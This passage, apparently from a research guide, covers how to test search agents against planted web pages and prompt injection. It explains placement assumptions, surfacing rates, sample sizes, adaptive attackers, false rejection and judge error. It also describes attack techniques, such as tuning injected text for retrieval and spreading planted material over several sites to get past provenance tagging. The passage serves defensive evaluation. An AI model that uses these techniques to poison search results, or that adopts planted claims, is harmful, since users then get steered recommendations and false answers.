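| The answer without the attack | The page changed the answer, when the agent would have given it anyway |

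A tester can measure which pages an agent opens only if the search tool holds back the page text, as it did in the test by Bi and colleagues. Their software also kept a hidden label on every planted page. If the tool shows snippets, the tester should record which ones contain the false claim, since an agent can adopt a claim without opening a page.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) also points out that an agent can believe a false claim partway through its search and still answer correctly. Bi and colleagues therefore recorded how often agents looked for and found independent evidence about the invented brand. A cautionary prompt raised that share from about 2 to 17 per cent of runs. It stayed at 17 per cent however well supported the planted claim looked, but agents recommended the brand in 38.6 per cent of runs when the claim had apparent support, compared with 28.6 per cent when it was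 a bare assertion. A tester who looked only at the recommendations could not have known that agents checked just as often when the pages were more persuasive.

Tests should count refusals and empty answers separately, because whether they make an attack successful depends on the attacker's aim. When Pagadala and colleagues put a passage containing the answer directly into the context of the model Nemotron, in 19 of 51 runs the model searched until it reached its limit and returned nothing. A seller gains little from that outcome, but someone who wants to disrupt the service has succeeded.

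### Isolating the effect of a cue

To measure how a title affects an agent's choice, the tester should change only the title and keep the page and the rest of the result list the same. The tester should then vary the address and the snippet in separate trials. Ye and colleagues changed all three together.

The names used in a test can act as cues. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published web pages for products from 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six products with the same specifications, one with its original text and five with text rewritten by different GEO methods. The name of the method appeared in the product's name. ChatGPT ranked the product from the most successful method first for 83.8 per cent of brands with these names and 76.3 per cent with neutral ones. The difference is only six brands and could be chance, but using neutral names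 avoids the possible bias.

The tester should also put the same result at every rank, as in the list rotation used to test source names. When Kong and colleagues gave ChatGPT the six products in one order and then in reverse, it chose that method's product for 73.8 per cent of brands in one order and 93.8 per cent in the other. A test with a single fixed order could have reported either figure. If a full rotation takes too many runs, the tester can choose the position at random each time.

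In the clean runs used as a baseline, an ordinary page should replace the planted page, so that the list stays the same length and the agent has the same amount to read. The clean and attacked runs also need separate caches, or a planted page saved during an attacked run could turn up in a clean one.

Invented facts prevent the model from answering from memory, but they also leave it with no accurate source to check them against, as in the product test by Ye and colleagues. Writing accurate pages about the invented product as well fixes this, much as Xiao and Yu supplied documents for both answers. The tester can then swap which claim is true in half the cases. If the filter does weigh 60 grams in half of them, an agent can't do well simply by distrusting every claim that a filter is light.

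### Finding out whether the page would appear

Most tests make the placement assumption, meaning they guarantee the attacker's page a place in the results. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on and defences for research agents and similar systems, and found none that tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product. They also rank attackers by ability, from those who can publish their own pages, to those who can edit other people's, to those who can insert entries directly into search results. A test that guarantees placement in effect gives the attacker that last ability, even if the paper describes someone who only runs a website.

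The real chance that an attacker's text surfaces in a search can be anywhere from zero to nearly one. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added text containing injected instructions to 11 document collections. For natural queries, the text never surfaced unless they had tuned it for retrieval, in which case it surfaced almost every time. The collections were fixed and searched by similarity of meaning, whereas a web search engine also considers factors such as a site's reputation.

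Instead of assuming that the agent will see the planted page, a tester can make the page compete with real search results. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) combined its own pages with real Google results for each query, ranked them all by similarity to the query and gave the agent the usual number of results. It kept its pages off the public web, where they could have been indexed and contaminated later tests. Ranking by similarity alone probably places an unknown site higher than a real search engine would, so this method gives something like an upper estimate of the attack's success.

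Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, went further and reran the whole search after changing a page. They built a collection of 171,003 web documents and chose pages that had reached the final top ten for a query. They then rewrote these pages with ten GEO methods and put them back in the index. When only the body text changed, the share of these pages in the top 20 at the first stage of retrieval fell from 58 to 53 per cent on average. After a second model reordered the results, 84 per cent were still in the top ten. That figure could only fall, because the pages were chosen for being in the top ten. A harmless edit of similar length would have shown how much of the drop any edit causes.

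The surfacing rate also depends on the search method. Pages rewritten by AutoGEO lost 36 per cent of their top-20 places under keyword search but only 2 per cent under search by meaning. Testers should therefore state the search method whenever they report a surfacing rate.

Publishing a page on the live web doesn't remove the assumption if the tester then hands its address to the agent, as Kong and colleagues did. The agent has to find the page for itself. It also has to search in the first place, a step that Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, includes in a formula for citations. For opening, the same reasoning gives

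P(opened) = P(agent searches) × P(surfaced given a search) × P(opened given surfaced)

Suppose an agent searches on 42 per cent of requests, a page appears in the results of 20 per cent of those searches, and the agent opens it 40 per cent of the times it appears. The agent then opens the page on 3.4 per cent of all requests, while a test that guarantees the page a place in the results would give a rate of 40 per cent. The three rates must come from the same version of the page and the same kinds of request, because a rewrite that makes a page more appealing may also lower its rank.

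### Scoring the search as a whole

These measures follow one planted page, but an attack can also make an agent miss good pages. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure that loss, though it didn't test attacks. It treats a search as a growing set of ranked lists. At each step, the agent either examines the next unseen document in an existing list ("select") or creates a new list, usually with a new query, and examines its first document ("spawn"). In foraging terms, the agent stays in its patch or moves to another.

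Each document examined earns a reward *r*(*t*), such as 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The score for the whole search is

score = Σ *w*(*t*) × *r*(*t*), summed over every step *t*

The weight *w*(*t*) sets how much it matters to find relevant documents early. If *w*(*t*) is 1 up to step *J* and 0 afterwards, the score counts the relevant documents found within a budget of *J* documents. If *w*(*t*) = 1/log₂(*t* + 1), a relevant document found at step 3 counts half as much as one found at step 1.

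Huo and colleagues compared four search policies, each with four retrieval methods, on a standard set of queries for which human judges had already marked the relevant documents. The best combination wrote several new queries at the start and retrieved documents with SPLADE, a method that learns which words to match. It then followed the move-to-front rule, which stays with one list of results until it reaches an irrelevant document, then switches to another list. This combination found a larger share of the relevant documents than any policy that used only BM25 keyword search, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap.

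To test steering, one could insert planted documents into a list, or add a whole planted list, and score the search by the documents' true value instead of the agent's opinion of them. The loss is then

lost reward = score in the clean run − score in the attacked run

Suppose an agent uses move-to-front with two lists and can examine six documents. Only the second document in its starting list is useful. In the other list, the first, second and fourth documents are useful. The tester then plants three worthless documents at the top of the starting list.

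| Run | Steps that find something useful | Score with a budget of six | Score with early finds worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 1.52 |
| Planted, agent recognises them | 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.49 |
| Planted, agent thinks them useful | 5, 6 | 2 | 0.74 |

An agent that recognises the planted documents loses almost none of its score, but one that is fooled keeps following the attacker's list and loses a third of its score under the budget, or half when early finds count for more.

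The framework needs two changes before it can fully measure steering. Its agents always take the next document in a list, so they need to be able to skip a result because of its title. They should also receive a negative reward for adopting a planted claim, since that does more harm than wasting a step.

### How many runs are enough

To compare two opening rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

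*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

About 36 runs per arm give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 14 and 42 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Those are roughly GPT-5.1's rates for the plain page and the buying guide. Detecting a difference between 10 and 15 per cent with the same reliability takes about 680 runs per arm. A test large enough to show that an attack works can therefore be far too small to show that a defence has weakened it by a third.

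The formula treats every run as independent, and repeated runs of one question are not. Martinez warns that ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. If each question has *m* runs whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs should be multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With five runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so the 36 runs become 108, spread over about 22 questions. Using the same questions in both arms usually reduces the number needed, because hard questions affect both arms equally.

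Answers also vary when nobody has changed anything. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeatedly sampled three AI search services and found that many differences in how often they cited particular sites were no larger than chance could produce. *Ask Again* (2026) recommends measuring many prompts before and after a change, since a shift on one prompt may be ordinary variation.

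A tester measuring how often an agent cites a page should count every run, including those that return no answer or no citation. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found that 42.2 per cent of ChatGPT runs returned any citation. If a page were cited in 20 per cent of those runs, it would be cited in about 8 per cent of all runs, so a tester who left out the runs without citations would report more than twice the true rate.

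### When no attack succeeds

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 308 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁸. This chance stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches 0.97 per cent, so a true success rate near 1 per cent is compatible with no successes in 308 attacks. At that rate, about ten in 1,000 similar attacks would succeed.

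The test by Chen and colleagues had 308 cases per model, of which 264 were attacks and 44 were runs without an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 264 attacks, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the attacks' success rate is 1.1 per cent. But the attacks reused the same 44 questions. If the outcome depended entirely on the question, there would be only 44 independent trials, and the limit would be 6.6 per cent.

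Small risks add up as an agent reads more. If every page carries the same independent risk *p* of misleading the agent, the chance that at least one of *n* pages does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

But the risk may be concentrated in a few tasks. The table compares a risk of 1 per cent per page on every task with a risk of 10 per cent per page on one task in ten and none on the others. Both average 1 per cent for a single page.

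| Pages read | Even risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |

The formula matches some experiments with several planted pages but not others. In the test by Chen and colleagues, one agreeing source misled Gemini 3 Flash 39 per cent of the time. If sources acted independently, three would mislead it 77 per cent of the time, which is what they found. In the Wikipedia experiment by Yang and colleagues, one copy of a false claim changed Search-R1's answer 48 per cent of the time. If copies acted independently, reading three would change the answer 86 per cent of the time, but the figure was 66 per cent even with eight copies available. For some questions, the answer probably would not have changed however many copies the agent read. A tester should therefore measure the risk with different numbers of planted pages instead of calculating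 it from the result for one page.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because nobody has tried to get around it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences first with existing attacks, then with reworded ones, and finally with a model that revised its attack over ten rounds in response to the defence. One defence failed appreciably only in the final stage.

Test results should also report the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but 66 per cent at the largest budget.

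Both of those tests concern injected instructions, but an attacker can revise a title in the same way. The tester could allow the attacker a fixed number of attempts on one set of questions, then measure how often the agent opens the page on a separate set. This would show whether the title works generally or only on the practice questions. The attacker should know the defence, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes. Luo and colleagues tested their own defence, provenance tagging, this way. It preserved the quality of research reports, but they could bypass it by spreading the planted material over several sites.

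### Honest pages and mistaken judges

An agent that trusts nothing will pass any attack test. A test should therefore also report false rejection, the share of honest pages that a defence makes the agent ignore or disbelieve. Agents normally leave some honest pages unopened, so the test should compare the same agent with and without the defence on the same results. The honest pages should include some that look doubtful, such as enthusiastic reviews of a good filter from a new company. Martinez warns that strict screening against promotion could penalise small publishers who describe their products accurately, so the test should report false rejection for small sites separately.

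A defence needs to be tested in both clean and attacked runs because its effects can differ between them. Bi and colleagues tested a cautionary prompt on ten models. When planted pages were present, the prompt made every model's answers less useful, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a two-point scale. In clean runs, usefulness rose for four models, fell for five and stayed the same for one. The prompt also added an average of 1.8 tool calls per question.

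Models that grade the answers make mistakes as well. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as adopting the wrong answer if a judge marked its response incorrect and the response contained the wrong name, so an incorrect response that only mentioned the name could be counted. They sent disputed grades to a second judge from a different model family. Simple software can fail too. Pagadala and colleagues' program for reading answers rejected 23 of Nemotron's because the model had put the answer line in bold.

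Judge errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 1 per cent of attacks succeed, and a judge catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of harmless answers. It will report a success rate of 2.9 per cent, and two thirds of the flagged answers will be harmless. If the tester has measured both kinds of error against human grading, the true rate can be recovered:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

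Clean runs also give a direct check on false alarms, because nothing in them can be a successful attack.

### When results go out of date

Search services change quickly, so a measured surfacing rate may be wrong within months, even if the agent is the same. Martinez cites a study in which only 18 per cent of the pages behind Google's AI-written summaries were the same after two months, compared with 45 per cent for its ordinary results.

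Kong and colleagues deal with part of this by freezing their product pages and recording when they took each measurement. Testers can then compare old and new models on identical pages, but the frozen pages become less like the current web over time. Testers therefore need two regular checks. Running each new model on the frozen pages shows whether the agent has changed, and running an unchanged model on live results shows whether the search service has. Once the company withdraws the old model, only the first check is possible, and a change in live results could come from either the agent or the search service.
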